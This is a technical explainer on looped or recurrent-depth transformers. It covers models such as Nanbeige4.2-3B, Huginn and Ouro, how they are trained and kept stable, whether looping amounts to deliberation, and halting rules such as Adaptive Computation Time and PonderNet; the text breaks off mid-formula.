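# Looped transformers and recurrent depth: can a language model deliberate without writing?

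## One pass, written reasoning and the looped alternative

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, is a neural network that applies the same layers, with the same weights, more than once before it produces an output. The transformer dates from 2017 and underlies most of today's large language models, programs that continue a text by predicting what comes next. An ordinary transformer runs each layer once per prediction. Looping lets a model take more steps of computation without adding weights, which interests engineers who want small models to do more. The model doesn't write these steps down, which is of interest to anyone who hopes to follow its reasoning by reading it.

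### From tokens to a prediction

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the first hidden state at the token's position, and the model's layers then revise the hidden state one after another.

A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions. It compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier one, and adds more of that position's "value" vector when the match is closer. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. A forward pass is all the computation behind that single prediction.

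To produce another token, the model appends the one it has just written and sends only that new position through the layers. The keys and values of earlier positions stay the same, so the model reads them from a store called the KV cache.

While the model reads a prompt, it can compute all the positions within a layer at the same time, but it must compute the layers in order because each one needs the output of the layer before it. The number of layers, which the designers fix before training, therefore limits how many sequential steps a forward pass can contain. A model with 22 layers takes 22 steps whether it is finishing "the cat sat on the" or giving the last digit of a long multiplication.

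This is less limiting than it sounds, because layers can divide up the work on some problems. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives the example of parity, the problem of determining whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Someone reading from left to right needs one step per digit. A transformer can combine the digits into pairs in its first layer, the pairs into fours in its second, and so on, so eight digits take three layers and 1,024 digits take ten. This works because the problem splits into parts that the model can solve in parallel. When each step needs the result of the previous one and no such split exists, a long enough problem requires more layers than the model has.

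### Writing as a way to get more steps

Chain of thought is the usual remedy. The model writes intermediate reasoning as tokens and reads it back before it answers. In a 22-layer model, the top layer's output becomes a token that enters at layer 1 on the next pass, so a result that took 22 layers to compute can be the starting point for 22 more. If the model writes 100 tokens of reasoning and then a one-token answer, it has run 101 passes through the same weights, and up to 2,222 layer steps can depend on one another in sequence.

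The KV cache also carries earlier work forward, but only between positions at the same layer. At layer 5, a new token can attend to what earlier positions had computed by the time they reached layer 5, and to nothing higher. In an ordinary transformer, the written token is the only route from the top of the stack back to the bottom. That route carries little information, because a whole hidden state is reduced to one choice from the vocabulary.

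Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind give examples of a model contradicting itself with and without written reasoning. They asked Gemini 3 Fast to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". The model, which had not written a number down, answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, which fits no number. Gemini 3 Thinking picked 42 in its written reasoning, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. These are two transcripts, and Mozer and colleagues allow that developers may have trained other models to avoid this failure. Still, the second transcript shows that later passes may not use a result even when it is written in the chain of thought.

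### A 22-layer stack, run twice

Looping is another way to return to the bottom of the stack. One example is a small open model released in July 2026 by the Nanbeige LLM Lab at Boss Zhipin, a Chinese recruitment company. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the lab's technical report, gives its size as 3 billion parameters, excluding the embeddings, which are the tables that turn tokens into vectors. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes explanations of model architectures, its stack has 22 layers. The hidden state goes through all 22, returns to layer 1 without becoming a token, and goes through them again before the model makes its prediction.

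If F is the whole stack and h is the hidden state that enters it, an ordinary model computes F(h) and this one computes F(F(h)). Each application of F is one loop. The effective depth is the number of layers the hidden state passes through, counting repeats, which is 44 here. In general, a stack of B layers looped L times has an effective depth of L × B. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) uses the same count.

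The model's weights take up no more storage than those of a 22-layer model, but Raschka points out that it needs almost twice the computation. It also needs more working memory, because each loop produces its own keys and values. The Nanbeige team tried letting the two loops share one KV cache, which halved the cache, but the gains over an unlooped model were consistently smaller, so they kept a separate cache for each loop. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) reports that reading a prompt takes twice the attention memory of an unlooped counterpart, which is usually harmless on data-centre hardware but can be catastrophic on a laptop, where the model shares memory with everything else.

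An effective depth of 44 also does not make this a 44-layer model. Raschka writes that looping "roughly doubles the size of the model", which is a useful first approximation. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) compares a model of twelve separate layers with a stack of four layers looped three times, and warns that the two are not equivalent even though both apply twelve layers. Layer 9 of the unlooped model can learn a function that no other layer performs, but the ninth step of the looped model uses the same weights as the first and fifth, so what they learn has to be useful at all three steps.

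In this simple form, the loop uses the same amount of computation for every token, regardless of difficulty. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 44 steps per token, where its unlooped version would run 22. Some other designs add a halting rule, which sets the number of loops for each input or even each token. The research models Huginn and Ouro use the same basic idea as Nanbeige and run more loops. For Nanbeige, going beyond two loops improved the model only marginally and made training considerably slower and less stable.

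The second loop adds 22 layers to the chain of steps behind a prediction, as many as one more written token would, but it passes on the entire hidden state, whereas chain of thought passes on a token. A model can also use both. Nanbeige's developers trained it to respond with or without written thinking, and with 100 tokens of reasoning before a one-token answer, the chain can reach 4,444 steps. The press reported in 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, and suggested that the technique hides the model's reasoning. Raschka replied that reusing layers does not by itself suppress a visible chain of thought. He grants that a model with more loops may need to write fewer reasoning tokens, but adds that a bigger model may too.

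### Recurrence over depth and over positions

The word "recurrent" causes some confusion here because it has long described repetition along the text. A classic recurrent neural network reads a token, updates its state and uses that state when it reads the next token. In symbols, sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the token at position t and sₜ is the state after reading it. A looped transformer repeats over depth, passing the same token's hidden state through the same layers again before the model moves on. Mozer and colleagues sort recurrent designs by this difference. They put looped transformers under "depth" and Mamba, which updates a running state as it reads, under "step". A few designs recur in both directions, including Coconut, which feeds a hidden state back in as the next input in place of a written token.

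An example from the same paper shows why the difference matters. A user told Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred had taken the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank, and asked whether he should wear boots or sandals. The model gave advice for a river bank. The user then asked whether Fred would find an ATM at this bank, and the model said he very likely would. Newer models make this mistake much less often. Mozer and colleagues attribute such errors to the depth at which the model resolves a word's meaning. At the word "bank", the lower layers hold a mixture of the two meanings, and only the deeper layers settle on the river bank. The lower layers can't access that settled meaning when they process later tokens, and by the time deeper layers can attend to it, the model may already have computed much of a wrong answer.

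A second loop ought to help with this case. The later tokens pass through the lower layers again, and this time the hidden state at "bank" already includes what the first loop computed. But if a state must change with every token, and each change depends on the one before, then each new version of the state must sit higher in the stack than the last. The second loop raises the limit from 22 layers to 44, but a long enough text will still reach it. Mozer and colleagues conclude that depth recurrence can make a transformer more expressive but cannot let it track a changing state indefinitely.

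The main reason to loop over depth, rather than carry a state along the text indefinitely, is that training is faster. A looped transformer can still process every position of a training text in parallel within each loop. If the network can update a state in an arbitrary way at each token, training has to proceed one position at a time, which is slow at the scale of modern models. Some designs keep the parallelism by restricting the update, but Mozer and colleagues note that the simplest of these, with linear updates, gain no expressive power over an ordinary transformer.

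### Reactive and deliberative mechanisms

Whether any of this counts as deliberation depends on what the word means, and a usable definition comes from an older branch of AI. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham's School of Computer Science, developed a scheme called CogAff that sorts the mechanisms of animals, people and robots into layers. The reactive layer evolved first. Its mechanisms "respond automatically to triggering conditions" (Sloman, 2002, *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*), either internally or externally. For example, people startled by a loud bang jump without first weighing up whether to.

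Deliberative mechanisms can do "what if" reasoning, in which they represent possibilities, compare or evaluate them, and then select a response. Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, gives the example of his own trip to a conference. Before he bought tickets, he considered several ways of getting there and evaluated them. None of those journeys had happened, so he could compare them only by representing them.

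Reactive processes can be complex and long. Sloman thinks that termites build their mounds, with air conditioning and nursery chambers, by reactive mechanisms alone. He also stresses how powerful a reactive system can become when its internal reactions form a chain, each changing an internal state that triggers the next. Taking many steps is therefore not enough to make a process deliberative.

People who write about language models often compare a single forward pass to a reactive mechanism and chain of thought to a deliberative one. The text so far triggers a forward pass, which runs through a fixed series of layers to a response. Sloman, in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), reports a common usage that counts systems running feed-forward neural networks as reactive because they cannot represent situations they are not sensing. With written reasoning, however,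 a model can set out two plans, find a fault in one and adopt the other, and later passes can read that text.

Both halves of the likeness are open to dispute. The 2010 usage predates the transformer, and it rests on what a system can represent, which nobody can read off from the fact that activity flows one way through the layers. As for chain of thought, a page of written arithmetic may follow a single line from start to finish without comparing anything. Mozer and colleagues go further and call it a "cop out" for ordinary step-by-step cognition, because models then use it for bookkeeping that people do without noticing, such as remembering which kind of bank Fred drove to. (It is no objection that chain of thought consists of many reactive passes. On Sloman's account every deliberative mechanism has to run on reactive ones.)

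Researchers also use the word "deliberative" differently. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, recalls that he took it to require weighing alternative courses of action, each several steps long, until he met researchers who applied it to a neural network in which the strongest of several competing responses wins. He calls that "proto-deliberative" and classifies it as reactive. Under the looser usage, a language model might count as deliberating whenever it picks the most likely next token, and there would be little point in asking whether loops let it deliberate.

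On the stricter usage, whether a language model can deliberate without writing is a real question. An ordinary transformer gets extra sequential steps only by writing text, so the analogy with deliberation can leave open whether the steps or the writing makes the difference. A looped transformer separates the two by adding steps without writing. Raschka holds that loops add hidden computation "just as ordinary transformer layers do", which would suggest only a deeper reaction. Mozer and colleagues expect a model to become more powerful if its cognition can move from written traces into its internal activity, but greater power would not by itself be deliberation. On Sloman's definition, the answer depends on whether the hidden state comes to hold alternatives that later loops compare. It is unclear whether a model that loops before it writes fits on either side of his division or whether the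 division is too coarse for it.

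## How the shared block is repeated and trained

Reusing layers goes back to 2018, when Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced the Universal Transformer, which runs one shared block a variable number of times. Yang, Han and colleagues credit it with establishing adaptive depth as an alternative to fixed depth in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026). By their account, theory and small experiments came next, and researchers applied the design to full language models only recently. Two of these models, Huginn and Ouro, both from 2025, repeat different parts of the stack and were trained in different ways.

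### Huginn, step by step

Huginn takes its name from a raven in Norse mythology. It has 3.5 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 800 billion tokens. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divide its eight layers into a prelude P of two layers, a core R of four and a coda C of two. Only the core repeats. If x stands for the input tokens and r for the number of loops, a forward pass goes like this:

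- e = P(x): the prelude runs once and turns the tokens into vectors.
- s₀ = random numbers: the state that will go round the loop starts as noise.
- sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, 2, …, r: each loop makes a new state from the old one and e.
- p = C(sᵣ): the coda runs once and turns the last state into probabilities for the next token.

At each token position, s and e are vectors of 5,280 numbers. R first concatenates them and multiplies the result by a learned matrix, the adapter, which reduces it to 5,280 numbers for the four layers to process. Adding e to s worked just as well in small models, but Geiping and colleagues found that concatenation worked best at scale.

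With r loops, the effective depth is 2 + 4r + 2 layers. One loop gives 8, the number of layers the model stores. The training average of 32 loops gives 132.

The choice of which layers to repeat is based on research into ordinary transformers, which found that the first and last layers were noticeably different from the others, while swapping the middle layers did little harm. A layer that still works in its neighbour's place has a fair chance of working twice in a row.

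R receives no signal of how many loops have already run. Geiping and colleagues tried adding one, but the resulting models could not make use of more loops than were used in training. In Huginn, the third loop and the thirtieth therefore differ only in the state that R receives. The weights can't encode a fixed schedule in which loop 3 proposes an answer and loop 10 checks it, unless the state records how far the computation has progressed.

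### Why the input enters at every loop

Feeding e into R at every loop is called input injection, and it looks redundant, since the state already contains the input after the first loop. A toy version with single numbers shows what it is for. Let the rule be

sᵢ = 0.5 sᵢ₋₁ + 0.5 e

and let e be 4. From a start of 0, the state goes to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75. From a start of 10, it goes to 7, 5.5, 4.75 and 4.375. Both approach 4, because every loop halves the distance to it, and after ten loops both are within 0.01. The number 4 is a fixed point: put 4 in and 4 comes out. If e were 7, both would approach 7, so the final state reflects the input and the start drops out.

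Without e, the update is sᵢ = 0.5 sᵢ₋₁, and every start decays toward 0. A start of 10, for example, goes to 5, 2.5 and 1.25. Using the input itself as the start doesn't prevent this. After ten loops, an input of 4 has shrunk to about 0.004 and an input of 7 to about 0.007, and the coda would have to distinguish the inputs by that small difference.

Geiping and colleagues make the same point with gradient descent, the standard method for minimising an error step by step. Each step needs both the current guess and the data, because the data determine which direction reduces the error. A procedure that used the data only at the start could not keep correcting its guess against them. The model also starts the loop from a random state, because earlier work had found that injection and a random start together help a loop settle on a state that doesn't depend on where it began, a property known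 as path independence.

The toy rule overstates the danger of losing the input when a model loops only a few times. Real layers have residual connections, which carry the old hidden state forward at full strength and add the layer's output to it. The input can therefore survive several loops without being fed in again.

### The middle or the whole stack

Ouro, introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), does not use injection. It was released in sizes of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. It has no separate prelude or coda and, like Nanbeige4.2-3B, loops the whole stack. Ouro normally loops it four times, compared with twice for Nanbeige4.2-3B.

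Huginn and Ouro differ in so many ways that comparing the finished models shows little about the effect of any one choice. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) therefore changed an Ouro-style model into a Huginn-style model step by step and trained each version from scratch on 336 billion tokens. Every version stores 28 layers and 730 million parameters and has an effective depth of 112 layers. The Ouro-style model runs all 28 layers four times. The Huginn-style model runs a prelude of 8 layers once, a core of 12 layers eight times, and a coda of 8 layers once (8 + 96 + 8 = 112).

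Moving the loop to the middle helped most with mathematics. The share of correct answers on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 20.8 to 32.8 per cent, while recall of trivia barely changed. Huang and colleagues suggest that a core has more capacity for refining the state when it neither reads raw tokens nor prepares the output. They may be right, but the change also doubled the number of loops from four to eight, because a smaller block has to run more often to reach the same depth. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the loop's position from that of the extra repeats.

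In the middle-loop model, injection raised scores by 6.6 points on a set of varied reasoning tasks with worked examples in the prompt, and by between four and six points on two programming tests, but lowered the MATH500 score by 3.6 points. In the toy rule, the pull towards e that preserves the input also works against any state that needs to move away from e. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest that a calculation may have to move away from the input as intermediate results build up, though they note that their experiments do not isolate the mechanism.

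The random start brought no consistent benefit. Compared with starting from e, it raised two of ten test scores by more than a point and lowered four by more than a point. This is limited evidence against a random start, because Huang and colleagues did not test what it is supposed to help with, namely path independence and loop counts beyond those in training. They also used only one model size and have not yet repeated the runs with different random seeds, so differences of a point or two may be noise. A twelve-point gap is less likely to be due to chance, and the complete Huginn-style model beat the Ouro-style one on all ten tests.

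The same team worked around a limitation of looping, which is that every loop has to use the same weights. They gave each layer 25 alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and a router that picks two of them for each token. This mixture-of-experts design is common in large unlooped models. The router receives a different state at each loop, so it can pick different experts, and it did. When Huang and colleagues forced loops 2 to 8 to reuse the experts chosen in loop 1, accuracy fell on all six tests. A shared block with experts can do somewhat different work at each loop even though its weights stay the same.

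### Training with a random number of loops

If a model always trains with the same number of loops, its coda only ever sees states from that depth, and nothing guarantees that it can read the others. Geiping and colleagues therefore drew the number of loops at random throughout Huginn's training. The draw has two stages:

τ ~ Normal(log r̄ − σ²/2, σ), then r ~ Poisson(e^τ) + 1

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, r̄ is the target of 32 and σ is 0.5. The first stage picks a typical loop count for the step, and the second draws the actual count, r, at random around it. With these settings, the typical count is below 28 half the time and above 77 in about one step in forty. All 4,096 graphics processors in the cluster used the same r at a given step, because otherwise those with fewer loops would have sat idle while the others finished.

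Drawing a large number of loops would make ordinary training use a lot of memory. Backpropagation works out how to change each weight by going backwards from the error through every step of the forward pass, and it needs the intermediate results of each step in memory. With 77 loops, that means storing 77 sets of results. Huginn's developers propagated the error back through only the last eight loops. With 32 loops, the intermediate results of the first 24 don't have to be stored for the backward pass, so the memory needed no longer depends on the number of loops.

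Injecting e at every loop also allows the prelude to train despite the truncation. If e entered only at the first loop, the backward pass would stop before reaching it. Because e also enters at each of the last eight loops, the prelude receives a gradient at every training step.

*Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (McLeish, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training takes about six operations per token for each weight in a step that the error passes back through, and two for each weight in a step that only runs forwards. If all layers are counted as equal in size, Huginn at 32 loops has 2 + 4 × 8 + 2 = 36 layer applications that the error passes back through and 4 × 24 = 96 that only run forwards. Training therefore takes 6 × 36 + 2 × 96 = 408 units of computation, compared with 6 × 132 = 792 without truncation. This is still eight and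 a half times the 48 units needed to train the same eight layers with a single pass.

Because the loops share weights, whatever improves the last eight also changes the early ones, but no error signal reaches loop 3 about how well it prepared the state for loop 30. This matters little if the state has nearly settled by then. It matters much more if the loops are supposed to carry out a long plan with distinct stages, since truncated training doesn't directly train the model to do that. In small trials, Geiping and colleagues found that training through the last eight loops worked as well as training through a randomly chosen number.

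Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro with an "entropy-regularized objective for learned depth allocation". The model learns to distribute its computation over different loop counts while it learns to predict text. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread, and including it in a training objective usually keeps a model from settling too early on one option, which here would be a single loop count. The model can then use the learned allocation to stop sooner on some tokens than on others.

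Ouro's training did not teach it to use more than the usual four loops. When Yang and colleagues ran the 1.4-billion-parameter model for eight loops, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75 to 58 per cent.

### When hidden states blow up or collapse

The toy rule from earlier also shows how a loop can go wrong. Write it as sᵢ = a sᵢ₋₁ + b e, where a is the share of the old state that carries over:

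- With a = 0.5, the difference between two starting states halves at every loop.
- With a = 1.1, the difference grows by a tenth per loop, and after 32 loops it is 21 times as large.
- With a = 1, the difference stays the same, but the loop keeps piling up input. For b = 1 and e = 4, a state that starts at 0 reaches 128 after 32 loops.
- With a = 0, the state reaches b e after one loop and never changes again, so the remaining loops are wasted.

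Geiping and colleagues needed three attempts to train Huginn. In the first, training soon stalled because the hidden states at all positions had become the same. Attention mixes information between positions, and each loop had mixed it further. For the second attempt they changed the adapter, the scale of the embeddings and the placement of normalisation, the operation that rescales a vector to a standard size. This run recovered from a similar collapse, but its predictions were equally good with 1 loop and with 32, because the core had learned early on to ignore the incoming state, much like the toy rule with a = 0. The third attempt worked, with a lower learning rate, which means smaller changes to the weights at each step, and normalisation both before each part of a layer and after its output was added to the hidden state. None of these problems had appeared in small models, where every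 placement of normalisation they tried had worked.

The opposite failure, in which the state grows without limit, is the subject of work by Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*. They write the update of a looped model as the toy rule plus a remainder:

hₜ₊₁ = A hₜ + B e + (what attention and the feed-forward parts add)

Now h is the vector that goes round the loop, and the matrices A and B replace the numbers a and b. Without the remainder, the state stays bounded when the largest stretching factor of A is below 1, which is a standard result from control theory. Adding e to the state makes this factor exactly 1. Joining the vectors with a learned adapter, as in Huginn, puts no limit on the factor. When Prairie and colleagues trained models of the Huginn type without its extra normalisation, the runs that diverged had learned a factor of 1 or more, and those that converged had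 kept it below 1.

Parcae prevents the model from learning carry-over factors that would amplify the state. Each number in the state has its own factor, computed as exp(−Δ · exp(θ)), where θ and the positive step size Δ are both learned. Because Δ and exp(θ) are always positive, the factor always lies between 0 and 1. The model can still learn how much of each number to keep. With Δ = 1, for example, a θ of 0 gives a factor of 0.37 and a θ of −2 gives 0.87.

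The analysis leaves out attention and the feed-forward parts, which do most of the computation in a real model and could make the state grow on their own. The case for Parcae therefore rests on experiments. Prairie and colleagues tried five learning rates. The plain looped model converged only at the lowest and Huginn's style of normalisation at the lowest two, while Parcae converged at all five. In a separate test with a 140-million-parameter model, training diverged until they constrained A. This is better evidence than the pattern among the earlier runs because the constraint was the only thing they changed.

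The constrained model had a loss of 2.97 on unseen text with eight loops (lower is better), but with one loop its loss rose to 8.99, which made it useless. Drawing a separate loop count for each text in a batch, instead of one for the whole batch as Huginn had, cut the one-loop loss to 3.38. Normalising e lowered both losses a little, and in longer runs it removed sudden jumps in the loss that had appeared after about 170,000 steps. With all three changes, Parcae had up to about 6 per cent lower perplexity on unseen text than Huginn-type models of the same size. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. The largest Parcae model has 1.3 billion parameters, and Prairie and colleagues say it is not yet known whether their results hold for much larger ones.

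A bounded state can still be a wrong one. Yang and colleagues trained a single looped layer on sums of two four-digit numbers, always with four loops, and then tested it with more. They compared twelve arrangements of normalisation and found that the type hardly mattered but the placement did. If the layer normalises only what it reads, each loop adds to an unscaled total, and the state grows until the answers collapse. If it normalises the total itself, the state stays bounded but soon settles at a point that gives wrong sums. Adding a prelude and a coda did not change either pattern. Random loop counts kept accuracy high for far longer in the models with growing states, although the states went on drifting. (Huginn normalises the total and still improves up to 32 loops, so the wrong-sums pattern is not a law for models of that kind.)

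Their remedy, called STARS, adds a second goal to training. For a real block, the counterpart of a is the Jacobian, a table that gives the effect of a small nudge to each number in the state on each number in the next state. If the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue is below 1 in size at a fixed point, small disturbances near that point die out. The full table is too large to compute, so STARS estimates the direction that the Jacobian stretches most, measures the stretch and adds its square to the loss. This penalty has a weight of 0.1, and ordinary prediction has a weight of 0.9. Training uses a random number of loops.

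On the sums, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent however many loops the model ran, but on Ouro it still fell with extra loops. Yang and colleagues used STARS to fine-tune the 1.4-billion-parameter model on 400,000 mathematics problems, and its average over five tests fell from 74.2 per cent at four loops to 65.6 at eight. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems, it fell from 70.5 to 53.0, about twice as much.

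Yang and colleagues treat a stable fixed point as the completion of a piece of reasoning. But some of their own small models settled firmly on wrong sums, so the two shouldn't be equated. A fixed point also doesn't show whether the loop compared several answers or just moved towards a single one, and a penalty on the Jacobian would favour both equally.

### From an unlooped model to a looped one

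Training a looped model from scratch takes a lot of computation. Geiping and colleagues estimate that Huginn used nearly as much in training as an ordinary transformer with 32 billion parameters would have. McLeish and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Huginn, looked for a way to use less and found that a trained unlooped model can be converted into a looped one.

Residual connections make this possible. All the layers of a transformer read from and add to the same running hidden state, so a middle layer's output is in roughly the format that earlier layers take as input, and a block can process its own output without producing nonsense. The converted models include TinyLlama, which has 22 layers and about a billion parameters. Its first four layers became the prelude, layers 11 to 18 became the core and the last four became the coda, while layers 5 to 10 were removed. An adapter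 in front of the core supplies the input injection. The resulting model has about 73 per cent of the original weights and, at 32 loops, an effective depth of 4 + 8 × 32 + 4 = 264.

To measure how much training is saved by starting from a pretrained model, McLeish and colleagues trained two looped models of the same shape on 120 billion tokens each. One started from layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and the other from random weights. After 1,000 steps, the converted model already answered questions better with more loops, while the other was barely above chance with any number of loops. McLeish and colleagues extended the two loss curves and estimated that the model with random weights would need at least about 950 billion tokens to catch up, and probably more.

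Converting a finished model into a looped one takes little further training because it reuses the training of the original. TinyLlama had already been trained on 3 trillion tokens and Llama-3.2-1B on 9 trillion. This therefore doesn't show that a looped model needs less training overall.

With truncated backpropagation, the forward pass takes most of the computation (264 of the 408 units in the Huginn example), so McLeish and colleagues started with few loops and gradually raised the average to 32. This reached the same loss with much less computation. They also replaced the usual optimiser, AdamW, after it produced spikes in the loss and eventually caused the run to fail. An optimiser is the rule that turns error signals into weight changes. Removing six layers had damaged the model's general language ability, so they added a "healing" phase on 26 billion tokens of ordinary web text before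 training on selected material. This phase raised the model's score on a set of science questions from 32.7 to 37.7 per cent. The unlooped TinyLlama, which had no such damage, gained only 1.3 points from it. The experiments used models of around a billion parameters, and McLeish and colleagues leave open whether the method works for much larger ones.

A model can also begin unlooped and become looped within a single training run. *UpLoop* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a schedule that does this with no more tokens or computation than training an ordinary model of the same size. The models begin with 4 layers. After about 10 per cent of the training, the schedule copies these to make 8, and after 23 per cent it copies the middle ones again to make 16. The copies then develop separately. After 44 per cent, the four middle layers start running twice, which gives an effective depth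 of 20.

The computation saved in the early stages offsets the extra computation in the last one. Compared with a 16-layer model, a step with 4 layers saves 12 layer applications, a step with 8 layers saves 8, and a step in the looped stage adds 4. For the smallest model, with 370 million parameters, the first stage lasts 4,560 steps, the second 6,305 and the looped stage 26,290. The first two stages therefore save 12 × 4,560 + 8 × 6,305 = 105,160 layer applications, and the looped stage adds 4 × 26,290 = 105,160.

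At that size the schedule reached a loss of 2.74 on unseen text, compared with 2.78 for the ordinary model. Two other looped models both reached 2.76. One looped from the first step and used 20 per cent more computation, and the other trained unlooped at full depth before it began to loop and used 11 per cent more. These gaps are small, and Liang and colleagues generally used a single random seed. However, the advantage over the ordinary model was about the same size at 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

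Liang and colleagues also suggest why it helps to start looping late. When the same layers run twice, each run produces its own error signal, and the two signals can push the shared weights in different directions. The researchers measured how well the signals agreed in the finished models, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Agreement was 0.37 for the model that had looped from the start, 0.51 for the one that had first trained at full depth, and 0.59 for UpLoop. Layers seem easier to run twice once they have learned a useful function.

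Like Ouro, UpLoop has trouble when it runs for more loops than usual. Liang and colleagues slightly disturbed the state after the first loop. The disturbance shrank to 0.87 times its original size at the usual two loops but grew to 1.9 times at eight, and the two rival looped models amplified it more. The schedule also does not save computation after training, since the finished model needs about 20 per cent more computation per token than an unlooped model with the same number of layers.

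## How the model decides when to stop

Every looped model needs a rule for when to stop, and the simplest is to fix the number of loops before training. Nanbeige4.2-3B always runs two loops. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) ran it with only one, and its text degenerated and its scores fell to zero.

Huginn lets the user choose the number of loops. It was trained with random loop counts, so the same weights can run 8 loops for a fast answer or 32 for a better one. But the chosen number applies to every token, whether the model is completing a common phrase or working out a sum.

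Some models compute the number of loops from the hidden state, separately for each token. Only this method gives a model control over how much it computes, which matters if deliberation requires such control. The control is still partial, because the user normally sets a threshold that shifts the stopping point earlier or later for all tokens.

### Adaptive Computation Time

The idea is older than the transformer. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with networks that read a sequence one input at a time, and let them take several steps on one input before going on to the next. After each step, an extra output called the halting unit produces a value between 0 and 1. The network adds up these values and stops when the total reaches 0.99. (The threshold is just below 1 because a halting value can approach 1 but never reach it, so a threshold of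 1 would rule out stopping after a single step.)

Suppose the halting values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running totals are 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3, so the network stops at step 4. Its output is a weighted average of the outputs of all four steps. The first three steps have their halting values as weights, and the last step gets whatever is left to make the weights add up to 1. This remainder is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the output is

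y = 0.1 y₁ + 0.3 y₂ + 0.5 y₃ + 0.1 y₄

The network averages its internal state in the same way before it reads the next input.

The final step counts for only a tenth because Graves averages the states from all the steps. He chose an average because it changes smoothly with the halting values, so ordinary training can adjust them. Picking one step at random would add noise that builds up over a long sequence. The average makes sense only if a mixture of two states has a meaning between theirs. Graves thought this a mild assumption, partly because training tends to concentrate the weight on one step.

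Without a penalty for extra steps, the network would go on for as long as it could. Graves therefore added a "ponder cost" to the loss, equal to the number of steps plus the remainder, multiplied by a time penalty τ. In the example, the cost is 4.1τ. The number of steps changes only in jumps, so training lowers the cost by shrinking the remainder. If the third halting value rises from 0.5 to 0.55, the remainder shrinks to 0.05. Once the first three values add up to 0.99, the network stops at step 3.

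This worked well on artificial problems. Graves gave a small network lists of 64 numbers and asked for their parity. Without adaptive steps, the network was wrong almost 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With adaptive steps and a time penalty τ of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5 per cent. On addition, the networks that used the fewest steps took about one more step for each extra digit. Step counts matched difficulty less well on logic problems, where some networks took more than ten steps on the easiest case, a single logic gate. The networks' behaviour also depended heavily on τ, and Graves saw no obvious way to choose it.

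Dehghani and colleagues built the method into the Universal Transformer, with a separate step count at each position. In *Universal Transformers* (2018) they tested it on bAbI, a set of short stories with questions. The average number of steps was 2.3 for questions that needed one fact from the story, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three. The standard deviation on the three-fact questions was 2.2 steps, so the count for any one word is weak evidence of how many facts the question needs. Many later researchers kept the shared layers and dropped the adaptive stopping, according to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026).

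### Stopping with a probability

*PonderNet* (2021), by Andrea Banino, Jan Balaguer and Charles Blundell, calls Graves's method "notably unstable" and gives the halting value a different meaning. It becomes the probability of stopping at this step, provided that the network has got this far. With the same values as before, the chance of stopping at step 1 is 0.1. That leaves 0.9, and three tenths of it, or 0.27, goes to step 2. In general,

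pₙ = λₙ (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ₋₁)

where λₙ is the halting value at step n. The table assumes a limit of four steps, so the last step takes all the probability that remains, whatever its own halting value.

| Step | Halting value | Weight under Graves's method | Probability of stopping here | Probability of having stopped by now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
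| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.315 | 0.685 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.315 | 1 |

PonderNet also averages the losses of the steps, whereas Graves averaged their outputs. Graves had found a problem with averaging outputs when he used probabilities of this kind and penalised the expected number of steps. His networks learned to give nearly all the probability to step 1, which kept the penalty low, and to continue to a much later step whose output vectors were so large that they dominated the average anyway. If each step has its own loss, large vectors at one step can't make up for a low probability of stopping there.

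Ouro's exit gate uses the same formula. After each loop, a single linear layer turns a token's hidden state into a halting value. When the model runs, the user sets a threshold q, and the token stops at the first loop where the figure in the table's last column reaches q, with no random draw. With these halting values, a threshold of 0.3 stops the token after loop 2, 0.5 after loop 3 and 0.7 after loop 4.

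Training such a gate is harder than running it. Later loops usually predict better, so training shifts probability towards them. Loops with more probability count for more in the loss, which improves them further and attracts still more probability. Zhu and colleagues found that, left alone, this process puts everything on the last loop. Their remedy is the entropy term in Ouro's training objective, which for each token is

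p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + p₃ℓ₃ + p₄ℓ₄ − βH(p)

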